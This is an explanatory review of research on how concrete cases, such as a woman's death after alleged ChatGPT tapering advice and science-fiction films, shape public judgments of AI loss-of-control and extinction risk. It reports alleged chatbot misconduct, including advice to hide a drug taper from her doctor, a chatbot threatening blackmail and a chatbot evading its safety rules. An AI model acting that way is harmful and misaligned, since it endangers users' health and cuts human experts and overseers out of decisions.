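# How concrete examples shape people's judgments of abstract AI risks

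## How do researchers study the effect of examples on judgments of AI risk?

People form opinions about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) partly from particular cases, such as a crash, a scam or a death in the news. Psychologists, political scientists and researchers in human–computer interaction study how these cases affect people's wider beliefs about AI. A *concrete example* is one particular case, real or invented, with identifiable events. An *abstract risk claim* concerns a general or future danger that no single past case shows, such as human extinction. Few studies trace how people get from a concrete example to a judgment about an abstract risk. Most measure something related, such as trust in one product or general worry about AI, so readers have to keep track of what each study measured.

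### From one death to a general claim

Bowen Wan, a Seattle woman with epilepsy, had taken the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine for several years when she learned that she was losing her job. She was having trouble with memory and speech, feared that this would make it hard to find new work, and asked ChatGPT to help her reduce her dose. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports what her family alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker. ChatGPT gave her a schedule for stopping the drug in about 25 days and later shortened it. Its replies described her symptoms as part of recovery, and one advised her not to tell her doctor. She asked at least 158 questions about tapering, according to chat logs. Some replies told her to talk to doctors, but most did not. Wan died on 12 February 2026. The medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected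 death in epilepsy, and the family claims that the lower dose contributed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by a large international group of researchers, names three conditions for future AI systems to escape human control. The systems would need capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity.

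Wan's story supplies little of this. The relevant capabilities include hiding behaviour from overseers, carrying out long plans and defeating attempts to regain control, but the chatbot answered questions and Wan acted on the answers. The alleged advice not to tell her doctor comes closest to showing propensity, since it would have excluded a human expert. But chatbots also tend to go along with what users seem to want (sycophancy), which could produce the same advice. The deployment environment was a chat window, without the kind of access to computing infrastructure that would let a system copy itself elsewhere.

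The maker could also still withdraw its product. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reported that OpenAI, responding to a separate suit over a user's drug overdose, said the conversations took place on a version of ChatGPT that is "no longer available". In February, OpenAI removed another model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026). To get from Wan's death to a loss of control, a reader has to add more capable systems, a tendency to resist people, an opportunity to do so, and the failure of every attempt to switch the systems off. Getting from a loss of control to extinction requires a further step.

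### What the risk terms mean

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, but many researchers use the word more loosely for any tendency to behave against people's intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, and adds that nobody knows whether such episodes foreshadow anything worse. Wan's chatbot may also have been misaligned by this looser definition. Someone who agrees that "AI is already misaligned" may be using the word only in this looser sense.

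*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. Official definitions differ on how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists alongside other definitions, refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum", and the paper notes that a chatbot getting around one of its own safety rules technically counts. Two survey respondents can therefore both answer yes to a question about "losing control of AI" when one is picturing that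 chatbot and the other the end of human government.

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It overlaps with loss of control but is not the same, because, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out, people could permanently lose control and still survive in a marginal role. *Immediate harms* are those that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation, fraud and job loss. They include Wan's death, if the family is right about its cause.

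Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is. Some dismiss the possibility. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence, but recommends monitoring the abilities that could lead to one. Because experts have no agreed estimate to compare answers against, an experiment can show that an example changed people's estimates, but not whether it made them more accurate.

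### Five judgments that studies often merge

A common definition of risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) adapt this definition from the US standards agency NIST in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. Researchers who ask a single question about "risk" are therefore asking about at least two things at once, and many surveys mix in others.

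| Judgment | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you that people will lose control of AI? |
| Likelihood | What is the chance that this happens within ten years? |
| Capability | Could an AI system do this, if it acted to do so? |
| Severity | If it happened, how bad would it be? |
| Policy support | Should governments restrict advanced AI to prevent it? |

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on news headlines. In the first, Hoes and Gilardi asked respondents how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They later recognised that this question might conflate likelihood with impact, so in the other two experiments they asked about capability, likelihood and impact separately. Respondents then rated existential risks well below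 immediate ones on capability and likelihood, but about level with them on impact.

People's support for action on a risk also does not always match how likely they think it is. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people attending a Harvard talk on the danger of advanced AI. Before the talk, the median answer put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 40 to 60 per cent, and 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of US voters, 70 per cent agreed with the same statement, but we can't tell from this how likely they thought extinction was. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2 per cent can still want governments to treat it as urgent, because the loss would be so great.

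People can also call for regulation without holding any belief about extinction. Watwe reports in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* that the family in the overdose case asked the court to make OpenAI pause its healthcare products. Someone can support that demand and still find the idea of runaway AI absurd.

One story can shift two of these judgments in opposite directions. A reader of Wan's case might worry more about AI but also conclude that chatbots aren't capable enough to outwit anyone. A study that combined both judgments in a single question about "risk" might record no change.

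### Two senses of "anchoring"

In psychology, *anchoring* occurs when a number or comparison that people have already seen draws their later numerical estimates towards it. To test for it, a researcher might ask half the participants whether the chance of extinction from AI is above or below 1 per cent, and the other half whether it is above or below 50 per cent. Everyone then gives their own estimate. If the second half gives higher estimates, the number in the question has influenced them.

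People also use the word "anchor" loosely to mean the case everyone starts from, as when they suggest that a famous crash anchors opinion about AI. Wan's story gives no figure for the chance of extinction, so if it changes a reader's estimate of that chance, it probably does so in another way, perhaps by making harm from AI easier to call to mind. Evidence that numbers shift people's estimates is therefore weak support for the claim that stories do. Researchers need to test that claim separately, by comparing people who met the example with people who did not.

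### What the main research designs can show

The simplest design is the opinion survey, which can show how common a view is and which views go together. If people who remember a death linked to a chatbot worry more about AI, the death may have worried them, or worried people may follow such news more closely. A survey alone cannot show which explanation is right. Surveys can also use examples to map which AI failures people recognise. For this purpose, Li and colleagues wrote 24 short scenarios based on reported incidents and gave them to 960 Americans. They attributed the failures to an invented chatbot called Waso so that opinions of a known product would not affect the answers. They did not test whether a scenario changed anyone's view of extinction.

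A *survey experiment* gives randomly chosen groups different texts and then asks all of them the same questions. Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, showed headlines to some participants and none to a control group. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the text. It is harder to establish which feature of the text caused the difference. A page about Wan differs from a blank page because it mentions AI, mentions death and is sad. To find out whether the *particular case* matters, the researcher needs another group that reads about the same danger in general terms.

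The Harvard study had no random assignment and no comparison group. Kestin and Soares asked the same audience the same questions before and after the talk, and the median estimate rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band. The 89 people who completed both surveys had chosen to attend, and they answered the second survey just after listening to Soares himself argue that AI is dangerous. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some may have felt social pressure to give a higher figure.

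Real events can sometimes stand in for random assignment, in what researchers call a *natural experiment*. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, describe the version most useful for studying public opinion, in which something unforeseen happens during a survey and researchers compare people interviewed before it with people interviewed after. Their example is the January 2015 attack on the French newspaper *Charlie Hebdo*, which took place during a European survey that asked about satisfaction with the government. The great advantage of this design is realism, since respondents lived through the event.

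The method rests on two assumptions. The first is that nothing else that changed over time explains the difference in answers. If a self-driving car kills a pedestrian and the company suspends its fleet the next day, later respondents are reacting to the death, the suspension and the press coverage together. The second is that the date of a person's interview is unrelated to the answers they would have given if the event had not happened. This assumption fails if interviewers finish the cities before they start on the countryside. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that it can fail even when the event is a surprise.

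Before-and-after comparisons work less well for chatbot harms than for crashes. Wan died in February, but WPXI's story appeared in late October, and its timing depended on lawyers and editors. If such stories tend to appear when worry about AI is already rising, the comparison will overstate their effect by including a rise that had already begun.

### Reading the size of an effect

Studies use different answer scales, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average:

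*d* = (mean of the group that read the example − mean of the control group) / SD

Suppose readers of a story rate the likelihood of losing control of AI at 5.5 out of 10 on average, the control group rates it at 5.0, and the standard deviation is 2.5. Then *d* is 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader's rating is higher than those of 58 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent if the story had no effect, and the two groups' answers overlap by about 92 per cent. An effect this size can matter across a population, though it would be too small to notice in a conversation.

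The measure works badly for estimates of extinction, because most answers are near zero and a few are very high. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers almost the same question as the Harvard one, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The few high answers increase the standard deviation and make a shift look small, so the change in the median is worth checking as well.

The results can also depend on who takes part. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, as did Li and colleagues. These participants are not a random sample of the public. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but the effect might be different among people who spend less time online. Many participants will also have already heard of real deaths linked to chatbots, so a new story is less likely to change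 their minds.

Most survey experiments ask for people's opinions within minutes of their reading the text. A shift in opinion could be a lasting change of mind, a brief effect of having just thought about a death, or an attempt to give the answer the researcher seems to want. Asking the same people again some weeks later, without showing them the text again, would help distinguish these explanations.

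### The chain from example to abstract risk

The route from a case to a belief about humanity's future has four steps:

1. **The example.** Someone reads about Wan's death.
2. **Judgment of that system.** They trust ChatGPT less with medical questions.
3. **Judgment of AI in general.** They trust other AI systems less too.
4. **Judgment of the abstract risk.** They think it likelier that people will lose control of AI.

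An effect at one step does not guarantee an effect at the next. A reader may decide that ChatGPT is unsafe for patients and draw no broader conclusion. Some readers may skip the middle steps if the story makes them think of machines turning on people. Others may become less worried at the last step because they have decided that AI is too incompetent to be dangerous on a large scale.

Even when every link in the chain holds, the effect shrinks along the way. In an invented example, the story lowers trust in ChatGPT by 0.5 SD, each SD of lost trust in ChatGPT lowers trust in AI generally by 0.4 SD, and each SD of lost trust in AI generally raises the perceived likelihood of losing control by 0.3 SD. If the story affects perceived likelihood only through these steps, its total effect is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06 SD. An experiment would need roughly 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an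 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small. With 300 in each, it would fail to detect the effect about nine times in ten.

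## Which examples do people already think of?

People have some idea of what could go wrong with AI before a researcher shows them a story about it. When pollsters ask people to describe the risks in their own words, they mostly name kinds of harm, such as lost skills or false information. They mention specific cases, including ones from films, more often in long interviews and online forums.

### Answers in people's own words

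Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). It asked the 57 per cent who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high for their main reason. *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, also from Pew, reports that 27 per cent of this group said AI erodes human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy. Another 18 per cent mentioned damage to accurate information, 17 per cent doubted people's ability to control AI, and 11 per cent mentioned crime and other misuse.

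The 17 per cent who mentioned control make up about 10 per cent of all the adults surveyed. People who rated the risks as medium might have said the same, but Pew did not ask them for a reason. Some of the 17 per cent may not have had runaway machines in mind. The example answer Pew prints comes from a man in his sixties who expected society to be too slow to regulate AI, which he could believe without thinking that an AI system would ever resist correction. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) also lists loss of control among the public's main concerns, alongside job losses and privacy, but its evidence includes a survey about discomfort with smart locks and emotion-detecting devices.

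None of the answers Pew prints about high risks describes a particular incident. A teacher wrote about children's curiosity in general, and a man in his forties wrote about criminals who fake people's voices, though he may have been thinking of a scam he had read about. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found an even less specific worry. In February 2025 they asked 1,716 US adults to rate AI science and scientists on 13 qualities. AI scored worst on unintended consequences, at 2.33 out of 5, compared with 2.85 for science in general.

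Jobs came first in a smaller study, *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), in which 330 Americans wrote down their fears about AI before seeing anyone else's. Participants mentioned jobs 144 times, misinformation 55 times and uncontrollable AI 49 times. The ranking may differ from Pew's because Pew asked about risks to society, while Moreira and colleagues asked participants what they themselves feared. The researchers write in their summary that the public fears AI getting out of control, but participants mentioned jobs about three times as often.

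Forums where people discuss harm from AI contain fuller accounts of particular cases. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, analysed posts from two Reddit communities, one about AI's dangers and one about chatbot addiction. They put 176 posts under addiction and dependency and 146 under alignment and existential risk. These counts are weak evidence about the wider public because they chose the two communities for these subjects. In one of their example posts, a user recounts about a year of dependence on a chatbot, until it wrote something so upsetting that the user wanted to stop. Another post is a thought experiment about how an advanced system might manipulate people to obtain its reward.

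### When the pollster supplies the list

Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI is not "very front of mind" for the general public, so pollsters have to design their questions carefully. A list of dangers can prompt worries that people would not have raised themselves, and it misses any that the pollster did not include.

In a May 2024 survey reported in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025), 1,330 US adults rated how "concerned or worried" they were about eight listed possible outcomes of AI's further development, from 1 (not at all concerned) to 7 (extremely concerned). They were most concerned about "realistic photos and audio clips" that spread false information to influence an election. Almost 40 per cent were extremely concerned about this, and another 18 per cent were very concerned. AI-generated calls and messages that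 trick people into giving up personal information ranked second, with just over half of respondents very or extremely concerned. Fewer than 30 per cent were as concerned about robots caring for the elderly.

The list had no item on extinction or loss of control. The closest item was that robots "could become sentient or conscious", which could happen without either. So we can't tell from the survey whether Americans worry more about faked election material than about losing control of AI. The survey also took place six months before a presidential election, which may have made respondents more worried about the election item.

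Two British polls show how much the leading concern depends on what the pollster asks. Ipsos' *What the UK thinks about AI* found that 59 per cent of people saw AI as a risk to national security, 45 per cent to society and 39 per cent to the economy. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), which surveyed 2,000 members of the public (Simperl, 2026, *More fear than hope*), found that seven in ten were worried about AI's economic impacts and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it creates. The King's College survey was about work, so it doesn't show that jobs worry people more than anything else. The two polls also measured different judgments, and someone can see AI as an opportunity for the economy while still worrying about redundancies.

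### AI among the causes of extinction

Few people name AI when asked what could end humanity. In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list three things they considered "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". About 9 per cent mentioned AI or robots, after weighting to match the population. The Existential Risk Observatory had earlier asked a similar open question, and about 7 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of Dutch respondents named AI.

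The polling firm YouGov had asked Britons a comparable question in 2023, but let them choose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named unprompted (Rethink Priorities, 2024) | Chosen from a list (YouGov, 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI or robots | 9% | 17% |

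Most people in the unprompted survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents chose about two on average. That helps explain why climate change, pandemics and cosmic events have higher figures in the first column. The figure for nuclear weapons is lower partly because Rethink Priorities counted answers such as "war" separately. AI's figure is lower even though people gave more answers. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may find extinction from AI plausible only once they see it on a list, and that others may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

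People who do not name AI unprompted may still think it could cause extinction. In an earlier US survey by the same organisation, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15 per cent, although the most common answer was about 1 per cent. An unprompted question measures which risks come to mind, so the 9 per cent figure is a poor guide to how many people would call the risk from AI serious if asked. The figure also dates from 2024, and more people may name AI now.

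### Metaphors for AI

People's metaphors for AI are another clue to what they have in mind. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" between May 2023 and August 2024. They collected about 11,800 usable answers and sorted most of them into 20 groups. Tools such as calculators made up 10 per cent of answers, brains another 10 per cent, search engines 9 per cent, robots 8 per cent and thieves only 0.5 per cent. Some of the robots came from science fiction, including the Terminator.

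A metaphor such as "AI is like a calculator" may show which features of AI a person notices, although it refers to no event and so is not a concrete example. Cheng and colleagues used language models to score each answer for warmth, competence and human-likeness, and tested how well the answers predicted trust in AI. People's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI, together with the date of the survey, explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. The metaphor groups explained another 3 per cent and the three scores a further 6 per cent. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. The results for willingness to use AI were similar.

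Cheng and colleagues did not ask how dangerous people thought AI was, and trust is a poor measure of that. Someone who compares AI to a god may trust its answers because it seems to know everything, and fear it for the same reason. The groups also mix hopeful and worried answers, as in the animal group, which includes both a dog learning tricks and a tame wolf with "potential to be dangerous". Cheng and colleagues also acknowledge that the metaphors may not cause the trust.

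### Films as a source of examples

Fiction gives people concrete examples with invented characters and events, but people rarely cite them when asked what AI is. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported a British survey that asked people how they would describe AI to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 156 mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Yet when the survey presented the storyline that AI might enable computers "to become more powerful than us", 44 per cent said they had heard it before, in the media or in conversation. Thirty per cent thought it likely to come true and 16 per cent thought it unlikely.

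Fiction comes up much more when people have to imagine a bad future. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of whom studied science or technology. Fifty of them brought up science fiction without prompting, most often to describe a future that had gone wrong. About a third used a title as shorthand and expected the interviewer to fill in the rest. One simply answered "Like the Matrix!" Some had never seen the films they mentioned and knew the plots from jokes and conversation.

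The students' examples changed as they gained experience of AI. Vicsek and Pinter held half of the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25. In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own use of chatbots, and they talked more about misinformation and job losses. Some thought chatbots showed that the films were exaggerated. Others wondered what would come next if ChatGPT could already hold a fluent conversation.

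### Have films changed people's views?

People can remember *The Terminator* without it changing their minds. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young looked for such an effect in a survey experiment published in 2018, which they summarise for Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which some campaigners call "killer robots". Using that phrase did not increase opposition to the weapons. Half of the respondents first answered questions about science-fiction films, which should have brought the films to mind, but this made no significant difference overall either.

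Carpenter and Young found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and that their opposition was stronger when the questions about films came first. The first result may only reflect who chooses to watch such films, but the second suggests that reminding keen fans of the films can increase their opposition. Neither result concerns beliefs about losing control of AI.

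Vicsek and Pinter asked students to imagine a very negative future, however unlikely, and asked separately what they really expected, a distinction the earlier experiment did not make. The students described uprisings and machine dictatorships vividly but mostly thought them improbable, or at least 100 to 200 years away. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought that films exaggerate problems that could occur in a milder form.

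Fifty-two of the 60 students said that science fiction had influenced them. This is weak evidence that it had, because people often can't tell where their opinions come from, and the interviews had no comparison group of people who had never encountered these stories. The eight students who denied any influence may have been influenced without noticing, and seven of them mentioned science fiction anyway. A few students said the films were so negative that they had become more positive about AI in response.

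### Generalising from fictional evidence

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people responded with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as if these were past cases to learn from. Screenwriters choose events to hold an audience's attention, so films would show machines rebelling whether or not real ones were likely to. The rebellion on screen is therefore no evidence about the real risk.

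Stories also include details that a forecaster would leave open. Suppose the chance of people losing control of AI is 10 per cent, and the chance that this would involve an army of humanoid robots is 5 per cent. The chance of the film's version is then 0.5 per cent. Someone who dismisses that version may be right, but has not considered the 9.5 per cent chance that people lose control in some other way.

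Yudkowsky also argued that stories can distort the thinking of people who don't believe them, because those people start from the story and adjust. One of the students in Budapest described something similar. She first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, and decided only on reflection that the future would not look like those films.

One reply is that an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. A film can suggest a hypothesis, such as that a machine might resist being switched off, and researchers can then look for evidence elsewhere. Many of the students used films in roughly this way, as thought experiments about control or dependence. Yudkowsky's argument does not rule this out, as long as nobody counts the film itself as evidence.

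But films cover only a narrow range of AI risks. Vicsek and Pinter found that students had much more to say about machine uprisings than about nearer problems such as bias and job losses, especially before ChatGPT was released. They also point out that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like science fiction. This is a mistake too, since film-makers would tell these stories whether or not the danger was real.

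## Why would an example change the judgment of a risk it does not show?

Bowen Wan died after ChatGPT allegedly helped her come off her epilepsy drug. No AI system in her story resists human control, yet someone who reads it may then think that people are more likely to lose control of AI. Psychologists have described several processes that could cause this. For example, the story might make disasters easier to remember or imagine, or it might seem like a sign of wider problems with AI. Most of the classic experiments are about other subjects, such as causes of death and elections, so whether the same processes affect judgments of AI risk still needs testing.

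### Availability

People who use the *availability heuristic* judge how common or likely something is by how easily instances come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued that this usually works, because people recall common events more easily than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes an event easy to recall.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, such as K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. In another experiment, people heard a list of 19 famous names of one sex and 20 less famous names of the other. Of the 99 people who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the sex with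 the more famous names.

People can't judge the risk of AI causing human extinction by recalling past cases, because there are none. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people try to think of a story that leads to it, and judge the event likely if a plausible story comes easily. As an illustration, which they did not test, they wrote that many people must have thought accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one.

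The same reasoning suggests that examples could limit what people worry about. Tversky and Kahneman cite a geographer's finding that people living on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as the upper limit of the losses they needed to consider. Similarly, people who read a series of news stories that each describe a chatbot harming one person might expect more such cases but still find it hard to imagine a disaster affecting millions. Availability therefore predicts that an example will increase worry about losing control of AI only if it helps people think of a way that could happen.

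How hard it is to recall examples can also affect people's judgment more than how many they recall. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to describe either six or twelve times they had behaved assertively. Those asked for twelve rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had struggled to complete the list. Someone who struggles to list a dozen AI disasters might likewise conclude that such disasters are rare.

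### Causes of death in the news

The best-known evidence linking availability to public risks is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). The researchers asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to compare pairs of causes of death from a list of 41. Strokes killed 85 per cent more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20 per cent of the students knew that strokes killed more people. On average, the students estimated that accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. They also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many.

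The researchers then counted the deaths that a local newspaper reported on 184 days. It reported 278 homicides and 29 suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death. People tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. After the researchers adjusted for this, the remaining errors correlated with the newspaper's coverage at between 0.5 and 0.6, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is consistent with coverage making some deaths easier to recall, but it doesn't prove it, since editors and readers may both pay more attention to homicide for other reasons.

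People's estimates of death tolls still followed the real figures fairly closely, with a correlation of about 0.9. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that this correlation hides large errors, because the most common cause on their list killed hundreds of thousands of times more people than the rarest. In one test, 30 students read an explanation of how publicity and memorable details distort such judgments, but they did no better than students who had not read it.

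News outlets other than the one local paper also favour dramatic deaths. The web essay *Charting Death* quotes a 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who found about three times as many newspaper articles about homicides as about all diseases. Diseases killed about 90 times as many people, according to the death rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* made a similar comparison for 2023, using three large US news outlets. According to the newspaper Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025), heart disease caused 29 per cent of the deaths in that comparison but received 4.1 per cent of the *New York Times*'s coverage of causes of death, while terrorism caused less than 0.001 per cent and received 18 per cent.

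News coverage can make a danger seem more serious without making it seem more common. Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *Medicine in the Popular Press*, asked 52 psychology students about five diseases that were often in the news, such as avian flu, and five similar ones that were not, such as yellow fever. The students rated the first group as more serious, at 7.8 out of 10 on average compared with 6.7, but expected almost the same number of cases of each, about 25 per thousand people. The symptoms probably don't explain the difference in ratings, because 12 other students who read descriptions of the diseases without their names usually picked the less reported one as worse. Repeated stories about chatbot deaths could have the same effect on how people judge harm from AI.

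### Imagining an event

Imagining an event can also make people think it is more likely, even if they have no memory of anything similar. For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked each of 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did.

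In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would get into a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of its results over the season did not differ. Similarly, someone who imagines an AI takeover might raise their estimate of how likely a takeover is, but not their estimates for the events that would have to come first.

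Carroll thought that imagining an outcome makes it more available. Students who also had to explain the outcome gave much the same predictions as those who only imagined it, which supports this view. Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers a different account. People who imagine an outcome temporarily assume that it is true and consider how well it fits what they know. They neglect the alternatives while doing so and become overconfident. If this is right, asking people to imagine engineers successfully shutting down a dangerous AI system should reverse some of the effect of imagining a takeover.

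Trying to imagine something can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe an experiment from the 1980s in which students read about an invented disease. Some read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who imagined having the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

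Most people can easily picture a patient following bad advice from a chatbot. It is harder to picture an AI system that defeats every attempt to switch it off, because few people know what the system or its opponents would do. A campaign that asks the public to imagine losing control of AI could therefore backfire unless it describes how that might happen.

### Dread

An example can also change people's judgment through the feelings it causes. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguish the fear or dread people feel immediately when they think about a risk from the emotions they expect to feel later, such as regret. Immediate fear can influence how people judge a risk even if they have learned nothing about that risk.

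Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky found in 1983 that the fear caused by a story can raise people's estimates of unrelated risks. They gave people a short newspaper-style account of a tragic death, such as one in a fire, and then asked how often various misfortunes occurred. The account raised estimates for many kinds of misfortune, and to the researchers' surprise, the increase was no larger for risks that resembled the one in the story. A happy story lowered the estimates. Similarly, in a field experiment prompted by the 2009 swine flu outbreak, people who had just encountered someone sneezing gave higher estimates of the risk of a heart attack, or of dying in an accident or from crime.

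If fear works this way, Wan's story should raise people's estimates of the risk of losing control of AI, but also of the risks of house fires and plane crashes. A story about a fatal house fire should affect judgments of AI risk about as much. To test this, researchers would need a comparison group that reads an equally sad story unrelated to AI.

### Accidents as warnings

In the late 1970s, Paul Slovic and his colleagues began to study why some hazards frighten people more than their death tolls suggest. They asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it twentieth. Yet the students and League members thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so they were evidently judging its risk by something other than how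 many people it kills in an average year.

Slovic's group had people rate hazards on many characteristics and found that two broad dimensions captured most of the differences. One was dread, which is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other was how unknown a hazard seemed, which is high for new risks whose effects people cannot see or scientists do not understand. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted governments to regulate it.

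In a 1987 paper, Slovic argued that these two dimensions also affect what people conclude from an accident. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand how trains fail. A small accident at a nuclear plant or a genetics laboratory can cause much more, because people take it as a sign that worse is coming. Slovic called this the accident's *signal value*. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to years of public opposition and expensive new rules.

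Advanced AI may seem both uncontrollable and poorly understood, so its small failures should have high signal value. But a failure's effect should depend on how people explain it. Readers may expect worse from more powerful systems if they think ChatGPT advised Wan badly because its makers can't reliably control it. They have less reason to if they blame an old version that lacked a medical filter. Fear alone would depend less on the explanation.

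### Single cases and stated rates

News reports often combine a general claim with one person's story. *Exemplification theory*, which the communication researcher Dolf Zillmann developed in the 1990s, holds that the story influences readers' beliefs about the whole problem more than the accompanying figures do. Cases are easier to understand and remember than percentages, so people rely on them when they later judge how common or serious a problem is.

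In a 1994 experiment, Rhonda Gibson and Zillmann gave people versions of a magazine report on carjacking in which the victims suffered anything from minor harm to death. People who read about the most extreme cases thought carjacking was a more serious national problem, even when the report gave accurate figures on how rarely such cases occurred. In 1980, Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett showed people an unflattering description of one welfare recipient and told some of them that she was highly unusual. Those people still became more negative about welfare recipients in general, much like those who heard that she was typical.

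Freling (2014) reports evidence that people do not pay more attention to statistics when the stakes are higher, based on choices between a medicine supported by scientific evidence and one supported only by anecdotes. The large body of research on whether vivid stories persuade people better than statistics is also relevant to this question.

The theory predicts that people who read Wan's story will overestimate how often chatbots harm people, even if they read in the same article that such harm is rare. Its prediction about human extinction is less clear, because Wan's death is not an instance of extinction and there is no rate of extinction from AI for readers to overlook.

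### Psychological distance

People often think of AI catastrophe as something that might happen to somebody else in the future. According to *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed, people think more abstractly about events that are far off in time or place, involve other people, or seem unlikely. In one classic experiment, students imagined an event such as a camping trip, either a few days or several months away, and sorted the things they might take into groups. Those who imagined the later trip used fewer and broader groups.

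How people think about an event can in turn affect how likely it seems. Cheryl Wakslak and Trope reported in 2009 that people who had been thinking abstractly judged events less likely than did people who had been thinking concretely. A recent death in the reader's own country could therefore make harm from AI feel closer and more probable.

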